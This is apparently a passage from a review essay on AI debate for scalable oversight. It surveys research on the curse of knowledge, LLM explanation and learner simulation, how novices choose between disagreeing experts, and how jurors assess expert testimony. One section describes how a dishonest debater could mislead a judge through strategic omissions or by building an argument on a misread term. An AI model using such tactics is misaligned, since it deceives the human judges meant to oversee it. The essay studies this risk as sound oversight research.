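Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) found that underestimating a layperson's knowledge harmed learning as much as overestimating it. Readers can't follow an explanation that relies on knowledge they lack, but one that spends its length on what they already know may never reach what they were missing. An expert who doesn't know the audience and tries to avoid the curse of knowledge by explaining everything from the beginning may therefore do no better than one who assumes too much.

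Debates have length limits, so a debater who retells the plot has less room for evidence. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who had not understood something could tell the debaters. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges, and these could not comment, so debaters had to guess what was unclear. The Freiburg experiments measured how much people learned from one well-meaning expert, but a debate judge has to choose between two experts who disagree.

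### Describing what experts do

Language models might explain better than experts because their training data includes explanations written for many kinds of audiences. They might also share the experts' faults, because experts wrote so much of that data. Researchers tested several parts of this question in 2026, with mixed results.

The most favourable result comes from Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They studied the tacit knowledge that expert tutors use when responding to children's mistakes in mathematics, meaning know-how that the tutors have trouble putting into words. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step procedure. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 real tutoring conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each conversation ended with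 a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. They asked the model to extract the experts' way of thinking, and it produced eight steps.

Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave most of them one version of the guidance, and had each person reply to five mistakes. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

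| Guidance for the novice tutors | Average points below the expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight-step list scored about as well as the experts, and about half a point better than novices with the experts' own procedure. This advantage disappeared when GPT-4o wrote its guidance from general knowledge of teaching, without the conversations. It also disappeared when the model was limited to three steps, as the experts' procedure was. Some of the difference may therefore come from how each set of instructions is organised rather than from what experts are unable to say.

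The improvement was also mostly in tone. Novices with the eight-step list came 0.82 points closer to the experts on caring than those with the interview procedure, but there was no reliable difference in usefulness. The list begins with acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' procedure, encouragement is one of ten options under a more general step. GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (rank correlation 0.71), so the difference in tone is probably real. But the model seems to have captured the experts' manner more clearly than their reasoning, and Cho and colleagues did not test whether any child learned more.

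A capable model was also necessary. In a separate test where models wrote the replies themselves, Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku did better with the experts' procedure than with guidance it extracted on its own.

GPT-4o was describing the tutors' behaviour from a record, so it did not matter that their steps had become automatic. A debater lacks this advantage because it has to explain how it reached its own answer.

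### Keeping track of what someone cannot know

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can play a character who knows less than they do. In one scene, a video game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics saying in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish and has been told that the character doesn't understand it.

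A model might mention a warehouse by luck, so Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, such as a wallet in the basement. The measure was

net use = % of replies naming the scene's own fact − % naming the twin's fact.

A model that only guesses should name the hidden fact and the twin's fact equally often and score zero, while a model that always reveals the hidden fact and never names the twin's scores 100.

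Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 when the character could not hear it. For example, one character complained of not understanding a word the others were saying, then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." When Zhang asked the models separately whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes answered correctly.

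Zhang calls this a curse of knowledge, but it differs from the human error in the earlier experiments. Tappers and informed investors misjudged what others knew, while most of these models judged it correctly and then failed to act on it. The result looks more like the failure of inhibition that some psychologists propose, although Zhang did not examine what happens inside the models. Zhang suggests that the models learned this behavior from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader. Consistent with this, they revealed almost as much when Zhang asked them to act as the scene's author and write the character's line.

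The strongest models did much better. Five of six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points in every main condition. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character knew, but dropped to 3 when Zhang gave it more reasoning effort. But how well a model did sometimes depended on incidental features of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the information about the scene. Four changes together raised Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at 1 or below. A debater that accounts for what the judge doesn't know in one format may therefore fail to do so in another.

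Zhang's most effective remedy was to remove the hidden facts from the model's input and leave only what the character could observe. This reduced average net use in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero. The remedy cannot work for a debater, which needs the hidden text to argue from it. A debater would also show the fault differently. It would build an argument on a passage that it has not quoted and the judge has never seen, even if, when asked, it would correctly say that the judge had not read the story.

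### Imitating a beginner's reasoning

A debater who knows more than the judge also has to predict how the judge will think. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared a model's imitation of learners with a record of real ones. The record contained 630 remarks from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. After each remark, the student attempted a step, and the software marked it right or wrong. Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark.

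GPT-4.1's remarks were longer and tidier than the students', and followed much more closely from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step and gave a nearly complete solution. On a scale of similarity in meaning where identical remarks score 1, its remarks averaged 0.16 against the students' actual remarks. The average rose only to 0.19 when Borchers and colleagues also gave it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback. This extra material also made its remarks even more unnaturally coherent.

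GPT-4.1 also estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right. Students succeeded about 36% of the time, but the model's estimates averaged 69% when it saw only the student's last remark and 83% when it saw the extra material. The estimates hardly distinguished students who were about to succeed from those about to fail. Given one of each, GPT-4.1 would have picked the one about to succeed 53% of the time with the last remark alone and 57% with the extra material, compared with 50% by guessing. The overestimate was much smaller when the model had to answer yes or no, so its size depends partly on the form of the question.

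These errors resemble those of Hinds's experts, who overestimated how fast beginners would be. But extra information affected GPT-4.1 differently from the Freiburg experts, who explained better when they were given an assessment of what the layperson knew. Much of GPT-4.1's extra information was about the problem, and may simply have made the solution clearer to the model.

Borchers and colleagues suspect that the novices models simulate are too tidy because models learn from solutions written by experts. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, suggest that a later stage of training may also contribute. They compared seven open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The original versions predicted and reproduced human conversation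 more accurately. The tuned versions assigned high probability to their own sentences and much lower probability to human ones. Since both versions of a model share the same initial training, expert-written text alone cannot explain why the tuned one is worse. However, Kang and colleagues studied ordinary conversation, so their results do not show that tuning caused GPT-4.1's mistakes about chemistry students.

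The chemistry study was small, covered one subject and used deliberately simple instructions. GPT-4.1 is also older than the proprietary models that kept the characters' secrets in Zhang's tests, and newer models may predict learners better. For now, there is better evidence that strong models can track what a person has not seen than that they can predict how a beginner will reason.

### Explainers who want to win

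The teachers, tutors and advisers in these studies wanted to be understood, and when they had accurate information about a listener, they used it to explain better. A debater, by contrast, gains when the judge believes it, whether or not the judge has understood the argument.

In the story of the ship, the debater defending the engineer usually wants the judge to understand, as a cooperative explainer would, because a judge who understands the story will choose the engineer. The debater defending the captain may need the judge to misunderstand, and so may leave out that the damage happened before the captain visited the engine room. The judge can't tell this omission from one that an honest expert makes out of habit, so a gap in an explanation is poor evidence of dishonesty.

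Information about the audience can also be used against it. Suppose the story mentions that the engineer "had the watch" that night, and the judge does not know that a watch is a period of duty. An honest debater who learns this will define the word, but a dishonest one could let the judge picture a stolen wristwatch and build an argument on that misreading. The opponent can correct the mistake only after noticing it, which is hard because the sentence seems clear to anyone who already knows the term.

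## How people without expertise decide which expert to believe

A debate judge has to choose between two speakers but cannot check much of what either claims. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a version closer to AI debate, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and must decide which to trust.

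Novices have no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in their opinions to rely on them. They therefore can't check an expert's claims against what they already know, as a scientist can when assessing a colleague. Some philosophers argue that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. That principle can't settle a disagreement between two experts, because it supports believing both, and they can't both be right.

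Jurors face a similar difficulty with eyewitnesses, but they can check whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman identifies five comparable checks on experts: the arguments they give, the number of other experts who agree with each, the opinions of people qualified to assess them (including the credentials those people award), their interests and biases, and their track records.

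### Judging the argument or the speaker

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if only experts can. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a program has a security flaw, and the judge has never written code. The judge can confirm that line 40 contains the command a debater quotes, but not that the command is dangerous. Technical arguments consist mostly of esoteric statements. Even a judge who accepted all of them might not be able to tell whether they support the conclusion.

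A judge who can accept the premises of an expert's argument and see that they support the conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification. Goldman thinks a novice who cannot do this may still have indirect justification, which comes from how the experts perform. For example, one expert might rebut every piece of evidence a second expert offers, while the second rebuts nothing. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the pattern suggests that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

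One objection to judging experts by how they perform is that people can learn to perform well without knowing more. Goldman accepts this about speed and smoothness, which debaters and coached witnesses can acquire through practice. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, adds that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Training a debater on a judge's verdicts creates a similar incentive, because it rewards whatever the judge finds convincing. Counting unanswered points may not be much more reliable, because a language model can nearly always produce something that looks like a rebuttal, and a judge who cannot assess rebuttals will count it as one.

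### When both experts are copies of one model

AI debate often sets a model against a copy of itself, which makes most of Goldman's five sources useless for choosing between the speakers. A credential such as a high score on a programming exam may convince the judge that the model understands security flaws, but both copies have the same score, so it doesn't help the judge tell which one is defending the correct answer.

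Differences in experts' interests and biases can help a non-expert decide which one to believe. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows who paid for a study therefore has some reason to trust it more or less. In a debate between two copies of a model, both gain by being believed, so the judge has no such reason to prefer either. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because other experts in the field will not expose them. Copies of a model share whatever biases its training produced. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of security flaw, both debaters may fail to mention it.

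The judge could also ask more copies for their opinion. Goldman uses probability theory to show when an additional opinion is worth anything. Let *H* be the claim that the program has a flaw, *X* the fact that one expert believes *H*, and *Y* the fact that a second expert believes it too. The two opinions together multiply the odds that *H* is true by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

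Suppose the first expert believes *H* 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The first fraction is then 4, and a judge who started at even odds should become 80% confident. A second, equally reliable expert who reaches an opinion independently contributes another factor of 4, which raises the judge's confidence to 94%. A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes contributes a factor of 1, because the disciple agrees whether or not *H* is true. Adding more such disciples also leaves the judge's confidence unchanged.

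A second expert who agrees with the first only 70% of the time also contributes a factor of 1 if that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Agreement should raise the judge's confidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. If those chances are 90% and 60%, agreement raises the judge's confidence from 80% to 86%.

Copies of one model are close to being disciples of the same teacher. Asking several of them can remove random errors, but not the systematic ones that come from their shared training. Models from different companies should be more independent, but probably less than they seem, because they learn from much of the same text.

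Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general, and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. In some cases, a follower's agreement does seem to count for something. A person who carefully compared several doctors before choosing one gives others some reason to trust that doctor, even if they now believe everything the doctor says. But a copy of a model did not choose the original after comparing it with others, so this example gives the judge no reason to count the copies' agreement as extra evidence.

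Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. A novice who checks many such predictions can learn that astronomers know things the novice doesn't. Track records can't help a judge choose between two copies of a model, however, because both have the same one. In debates with assigned sides, that record would mostly show that the model defends false answers about half the time.

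The debate procedure can also have a useful track record. Researchers can hold debates on questions with known answers and count how often the judge chooses correctly. A later judge can trust the winning side as much as that record supports, if the new questions resemble the old ones. That resemblance is hard to confirm for the questions that matter most to scalable oversight, because it may be impossible to check the answers afterwards.

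The arguments are then the only evidence that favours one copy over the other. Direct justification works as before wherever the judge can follow the argument. Indirect justification has to work differently, because the copies know the same things and greater expertise cannot explain why one performs better. The better performer may have been lucky, may be defending an answer that appeals to the judge's biases, or may be defending the truth, if the truth is easier to defend. A judge who goes by the copies' performance is therefore relying on Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

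### Why poor explanations can satisfy

A judge who decides based on the arguments needs to know which ones they have understood, but people often overestimate their understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated themselves lower after trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The experts who overrated their grasp of their old college subjects had a similar illusion.

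Irrelevant science can also make an explanation seem better than it is. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, including the curse of knowledge. The good explanation of the curse was that people have trouble taking the point of view of somebody who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which restates the finding. Some participants read versions that also attributed the curse to "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which doesn't explain it.

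Novices, neuroscience students and experts all rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts'. It even lowered experts' ratings of good explanations. The samples were small (81 novices, 22 students and 48 experts), but later work mostly supports the result. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people online and found that the neuroscience had its effect mainly on those with less expertise. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a small effect on laypeople, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

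For a debate judge, the effect may be smaller still. In the meta-analysis, irrelevant neuroscience increased people's satisfaction with an explanation more than it changed mock verdicts or how convincing people found the material. Pictures of brains seem to have very little effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated a well-known experiment on such pictures ten times with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, they found that a brain image raised credibility by 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

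Technical vocabulary has a similar effect, with better evidence on how it works. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one example, participants read explanations of why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. A circular one said that crushing the sweet can result in visible light. Another was just as circular but added that "charged leptons collide" and mentioned electromagnetic waves. A complete one said that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, whose discharge leads to the light.

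Adding jargon to circular explanations raised their average satisfaction rating from 2.81 to 3.49. Complete explanations without jargon averaged 4.40 in a separate group, so the jargon closed about two-fifths of the gap without explaining anything. Adding jargon to complete explanations did not make them more satisfying, and replacing their ordinary words with jargon made them less so. Jargon also tended to make both kinds of explanation harder to understand.

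Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar words fill it. Participants reported fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon. The effect appeared even with invented words such as "dryholysis", which readers could not have understood. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but this cannot fully explain why circular explanations became more satisfying, because jargon also made the writers of complete explanations seem more expert without making those explanations more satisfying.

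The illusion weakened when people had to use what they had read. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question, and in another they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. Both tasks reduced the advantage of jargon, though neither removed it. After reading a version with jargon, people used jargon in only 22% of the explanations they wrote.

Debate offers some protection here because an opponent can point out that "charged leptons" do not explain the light. If the rules allow questions, the judge can also ask about it. But the debater can answer with more jargon, whereas participants in these experiments had to come up with an answer on their own. A judge might do better to try restating the argument before asking questions.

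### Plain language and confidence

Making debaters write plainly could stop them from hiding weak arguments behind jargon, but it might also make readers too confident in their own judgement. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues call this the "easiness effect of science popularization". They found that people trusted their own judgement more, and were less keen to consult somebody more knowledgeable, after reading articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. They suggest that a simplified account may leave readers feeling that they already have a fairly complete picture.

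The study had 73 participants, which Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* described as too few to rely on. A much larger study did not find the effect. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with more or less jargon, then asked how certain they were of their opinion of it and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon did not make readers overconfident. It also made the author seem more honest and better intentioned, and no less expert. The studies also differed in their texts, since the smaller one used articles for the public, which usually leave out qualifications and detail as well as technical terms. Readers may become overconfident because those qualifications and details are missing, rather than because the words are easy.

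Helping a judge understand a subject can conflict with keeping the judge's confidence in check. Before a debate, a judge may know nothing about the subject and be aware of that. Afterwards the judge knows a little, and Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) describes research that linked a little scientific knowledge to overconfidence. Jargon can have the opposite effect. In several of their experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo found that it made readers more willing to defer to experts, which is often sensible for someone who cannot assess the science.

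A judge cannot simply defer to the experts, though, because they disagree and need the judge to decide between them. The closest the judge can come to consulting an expert is to let the debate continue. An overconfident judge may stop too early, especially if each further round lowers the judge's score, as it did in the human debates about stories. Making debaters use harder language would be a poor way to prevent this, because it would also make their arguments harder to follow. Measuring the judge's calibration would show whether plain arguments make the judge overconfident.

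### Cues that laypeople use well

These experiments can make laypeople seem easier to fool than they are. In the study by Väth and colleagues, people at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, with or without the irrelevant neuroscience. The difference was only about 0.7 points on a scale from −3 to 3, but even some people with years of experience in neuroscience gave high ratings to explanations that merely repeated the result.

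Comparing explanations side by side seems to help people without expertise choose the better one. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly and were generally successful at choosing the good ones. This is encouraging for debate, which also presents two accounts together, but a debate judge's task is harder. The bad explanations in this line of research mostly repeat the finding they are supposed to explain, which a reader can notice without knowing any psychology, whereas a capable debater defending a false answer would give reasons for it.

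Laypeople also respond to some differences in wording that matter. "The drug reduced pain" describes what happened in a study, while "the drug reduces pain" makes a broader claim that the study may not support. *Generics in science communication* found that its participants, who included both laypeople and scientists, generally rated past-tense conclusions as more credible than broader ones. They were right to, but a debater who learns that judges prefer cautious wording can use it to defend a false answer as easily as a true one.

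The evidence on how people judge the experts themselves is mixed. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, had 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about DNA left by touching an object, and varied the expert's education, gender and contact with the evidence. Only the jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert the witness seemed and, through that, their verdicts. The jurors were right to give gender little weight, and it is reasonable to judge a witness by the quality of the explanation, but jargon makes people more satisfied with circular explanations.

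Gittings and colleagues also point out that it isn't irrational for jurors to consider which side hired an expert. Goldman likewise holds that a clear difference in interests is a legitimate reason to trust one expert more. According to The National Law Review, jurors may become suspicious when one expert receives $300,000 and the opposing expert $30,000. This is advice for lawyers rather than experimental evidence, and it doesn't show that jurors give the difference the right weight. The larger fee might reflect more work or a better expert, and the lower-paid expert was also paid by one side.

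Even trusting jargon can make sense, because learning a field's vocabulary takes effort and a person who uses it fluently has usually studied the field. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers may treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for knowledge that other people have. A language model, however, can use the vocabulary of almost any field, whether or not its argument is sound. Cruz and Lombrozo add that models may learn to include jargon by default, because they learn from text that reflects what readers find satisfying.

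## What jurors understand of expert testimony

Trials are the closest parallel to AI debate that researchers have studied at length. Two sides with opposite interests hire experts, lawyers cross-examine the other side's expert, and people who know little about the subject decide whom to believe. Learned Hand, later one of America's best-known judges, wrote in 1901 that jurors must choose between two experts who both rely on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own", when they need experts only because they lack that experience.

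In *Juries Judging Science*, a review of the research, Hans (2025) gives the example of the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. Experts disagreed about whether Roundup had caused the plaintiffs' cancers. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for Monsanto, the manufacturer. After one plaintiff won, the trial judge wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific question.

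An AI debater combines two roles that courts keep apart, the lawyer who wants to win and the expert who should tell the truth. The gap between jurors and experts is mostly one of expertise, because jurors hear everything the experts say and may still be unable to assess it. Researchers who study real trials usually can't tell whether the verdict was right. In mock-jury experiments, researchers write the testimony, so they can make one expert's evidence better than the other's and see whether jurors notice.

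### When jurors cannot follow the testimony

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether jurors rely on an expert's credentials when the testimony is too hard to understand. They showed 54 people from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a mock trial. A worker claimed that polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. One expert testified for each side, and the only question was whether PCBs had caused the illness.

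The plaintiff's expert appeared in four versions, which varied his credentials and his language. He either had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 publications on cancer, or had studied at obscure institutions and published much less. He spoke either plainly or technically, saying "liver disease" in the plain versions and "hepatomegaly" in the technical ones. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. The defence's expert always had excellent credentials and spoke technically.

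| Plaintiff's expert | Voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, weaker credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, weaker credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials helped the expert when he spoke technically and seemed to hurt him when he spoke plainly, although the second effect was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues speculate that people expect an eminent scientist to sound technical and react badly when he does not.

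The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look because each group had only 12 to 16 people. The first two percentages correspond to 11 people out of 12 and 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.001 for that difference, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The jurors' estimates of what caused the cancer support the conclusion better, since the effect of credentials on them clearly depended on how the expert spoke. The jurors heard no cross-examination and did not discuss the case.

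*The "Hired Gun" Effect* later reported that mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often, especially when the testimony was complex. In a 2016 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, identical forensic evidence seemed stronger when it came from a more experienced examiner. However, in Gittings and colleagues' much larger 2025 study of DNA testimony, jurors' satisfaction with the explanation mattered more consistently than the expert's education.

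A judge can't use credentials to choose between two copies of the same model but may still, like a juror, rely on other cues when the argument is too hard to follow. Cooper and colleagues wondered whether jurors who knew nothing about an expert's credentials would go by his posture, smile or clothing. In a written debate, a judge might go by a confident tone or a large number of quotations.

### What jurors ask about and where they go wrong

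Jurors in real trials pay more attention to content than the PCB experiment might suggest. Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and concluded that the jurors assessed both the expert and the content of the testimony. Interviews depend on what jurors remember and are willing to admit, but Shari Diamond and colleagues obtained a more direct record by filming the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. According to Hans, jurors asked the experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience and a third concerned causation. During deliberations, the jurors who best understood the evidence helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

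Asking about causation shows that jurors are trying to follow the argument, but they can still misunderstand the answers. In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) tested how well 480 people from a jury pool understood a video of a robbery trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs in a sweatshirt. Understanding was moderately good overall and better among people with more education, though some misunderstood terms or drew the wrong conclusions. People with more reservations about science also understood the evidence less accurately.

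Many of the difficulties concerned probability. The prosecution told jurors that the DNA test excluded 99.98% of people as the source of the hairs, so about one person in 5,000 would match by chance. In a city of 100,000, that is 20 people. A juror who concludes that there is a 99.98% chance the hairs are the defendant's commits the prosecutor's fallacy, which ignores all the other evidence. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match because 19 or 20 other people in the city would match.

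The correct method is to combine the match with the other evidence. If the defendant's own hair would certainly match, the result multiplies the odds that the hairs are his by 5,000. Suppose the rest of the evidence puts those odds at 1 to 1,000. The match raises them to 5 to 1, or 83%, so it is neither conclusive nor irrelevant. A companion paper, *Science in the Jury Box: Jurors' Views and Understanding of Mitochondrial DNA Evidence*, found that the 99.98% figure did not overwhelm jurors, and that their errors favoured the defence more often than the prosecution.

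Verdicts in real cases offer another check. In a 1960s study, trial judges recorded how they would have decided cases that juries were hearing, and they agreed with the jury 78% of the time in both criminal and civil cases. Disagreement was no more common in difficult cases, where jurors should misunderstand the evidence more often, and Hans takes this as a sign that jurors' misunderstanding is not the main cause of disagreement. The inference is weaker for scientific evidence, because trial judges are not scientists either, and a judge and jury may agree because they misunderstood the expert in the same way. Only about 7% of American federal judges majored in science or technology.

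Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined 13 complex trials and considered the verdicts at least moderately defensible in 11. One mistake he found was in a case brought jointly by several plaintiffs with asbestosis, a lung disease. Their expert testified that the disease gets progressively worse, and the jury awarded damages on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The jurors had reasoned sensibly from what they heard, but the disease varies a great deal, and the defence called no witness to explain this. A judge in an AI debate also depends on the opposing debater for rebuttals, and can't notice when one is missing.

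### Noticing a flawed study

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court relied on an assumption much like the one behind AI debate. The ruling made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. If some got through, the justices expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions to the jury to limit the harm. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of the time since then testing whether these safeguards work, and describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

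In one series of experiments, Kovera and Bradley McAuliff used a workplace harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women. They varied the quality of this study. One version had no control group of men who did not see the material, so nobody could tell whether the men would have behaved the same way without it. Another contained a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. In a third, the experimenter's expectations could have influenced what the men did.

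These flaws made no difference to whether trial judges would admit the testimony. Lawyers questioned the design of the good study as often as that of the bad ones, and about 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony. In several experiments by McAuliff, Kovera and others, jurors also failed to recognise the three flaws. Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults correctly identified the value of a control group, but it is probably easier to say why a control group is useful when asked than to notice that an expert has not mentioned one.

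*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowing about good methods and using that knowledge. The researchers gave participants short criminal cases in which research on false memories cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. Before starting, everyone read a glossary of research terms and had to answer questions about it correctly. Each of the two experiments included about 90 laypeople and a similar number of people with doctorates.

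In the first experiment, laypeople's average confidence in the research was 68 out of 100 when it had about 1,000 participants and 53 when it had about ten. They paid no attention to whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance. In the second experiment, people with doctorates, but not laypeople, had more confidence in replications and meta-analyses (which combine the results of many studies) than in single original studies. None of these features affected how guilty either group thought the suspect was.

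That last result does not necessarily show bad reasoning, since even good research on memory in general may be weak evidence about whether a particular witness was mistaken. Wiechert and colleagues also caution that they were not simulating a trial, because participants read brief summaries and heard no expert. Still, a protocol could improve a judge's opinion of the evidence without improving the judge's decision, so experiments need to measure both.

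Cross-examination can help jurors notice some flaws but not others. In the experiments that Kovera describes, a scientifically informed cross-examination made jurors recognise that a missing control group was a problem. It did not help when a study failed to measure what it claimed to measure, or when an expert had used an unreliable psychological test. This may be because a lawyer can explain a missing control group in a sentence, while the other flaws require jurors to understand more about measurement. If so, an opposing debater will be most useful for errors that are easy to understand once pointed out.

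### Better discrimination or more doubt

If jurors trust an expert less after a second expert criticises the first one's bad study, the criticism may have helped them recognise the study's flaws, or it may have made them as doubtful as they would have been about a good study. To distinguish these possibilities, Levett and Kovera varied both the quality of the first expert's research and whether a second expert opposed it.

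Let *S* be the average rating of an expert with a sound study and *F* that of an expert with a flawed one. The subscript 0 means that no second expert testified and 1 means that one did. The improvement in jurors' ability to tell the two apart is

(*S*₁ − *F*₁) − (*S*₀ − *F*₀).

For example, jurors who hear no opposition might rate the sound expert 7 out of 10 and the flawed expert 6. If opposition changes the ratings to 7 and 3, the difference grows from 1 to 4, an improvement of 3. If it changes them to 5 and 4, jurors trust both experts less, but the difference is still 1, so there is no improvement. Researchers who tested only the flawed expert would find lower trust in both cases and might count both as successes.

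In Levett and Kovera's research, which Hans reviews, mock jurors recognised when an expert's research was better. Hearing an opposing expert made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the first expert's evidence was good, but no more sensitive to differences in quality. Kovera explains that the disagreement led jurors to question whether other scientists accepted the research, and so to doubt both experts. Levett then ran three more studies, reported in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, on why opposing experts were failing to help jurors judge research. Even an opposing expert who addressed the other's methods might not help jurors judge them.

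Jurors who doubt every expert hurt whichever side needs its expert more. A debate judge who doubted both debaters would stay near 50% on both answers. Under the scoring rule in the story experiments, a judge at 50% earns −1 before any deduction for extra rounds, the same as a judge who heard no argument and admitted to guessing. A debate judge also has less reason than a juror to treat disagreement as informative, because experts in court may disagree when the science is unsettled, whereas debaters disagree because the experimenters told them to.

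An opposing expert can do better than this. In a later experiment by Jones and Kovera, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the first expert's study and explain why they undermined its conclusion. Jurors then became better at telling good research from bad. Hans also describes experiments in which defence experts greatly reduced the effect of the prosecution's fingerprint and firearms evidence. Those results are harder to interpret, because general scepticism would also reduce that effect.

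Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to debate conditions. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them a recorded trial about PCBs and cancer. One expert described a sound experiment on rats. The other described one that had no control group, used unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers swapped which side had the sound experiment, so that a preference for plaintiffs or companies could not explain the results.

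Half the juries heard lawyers cross-examine both experts only about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. The other half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the bad experiment. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case.

| Cross-examination | Sound expert, before and after | Flawed expert, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | 4.64, 4.76 | 4.88, 4.36 |
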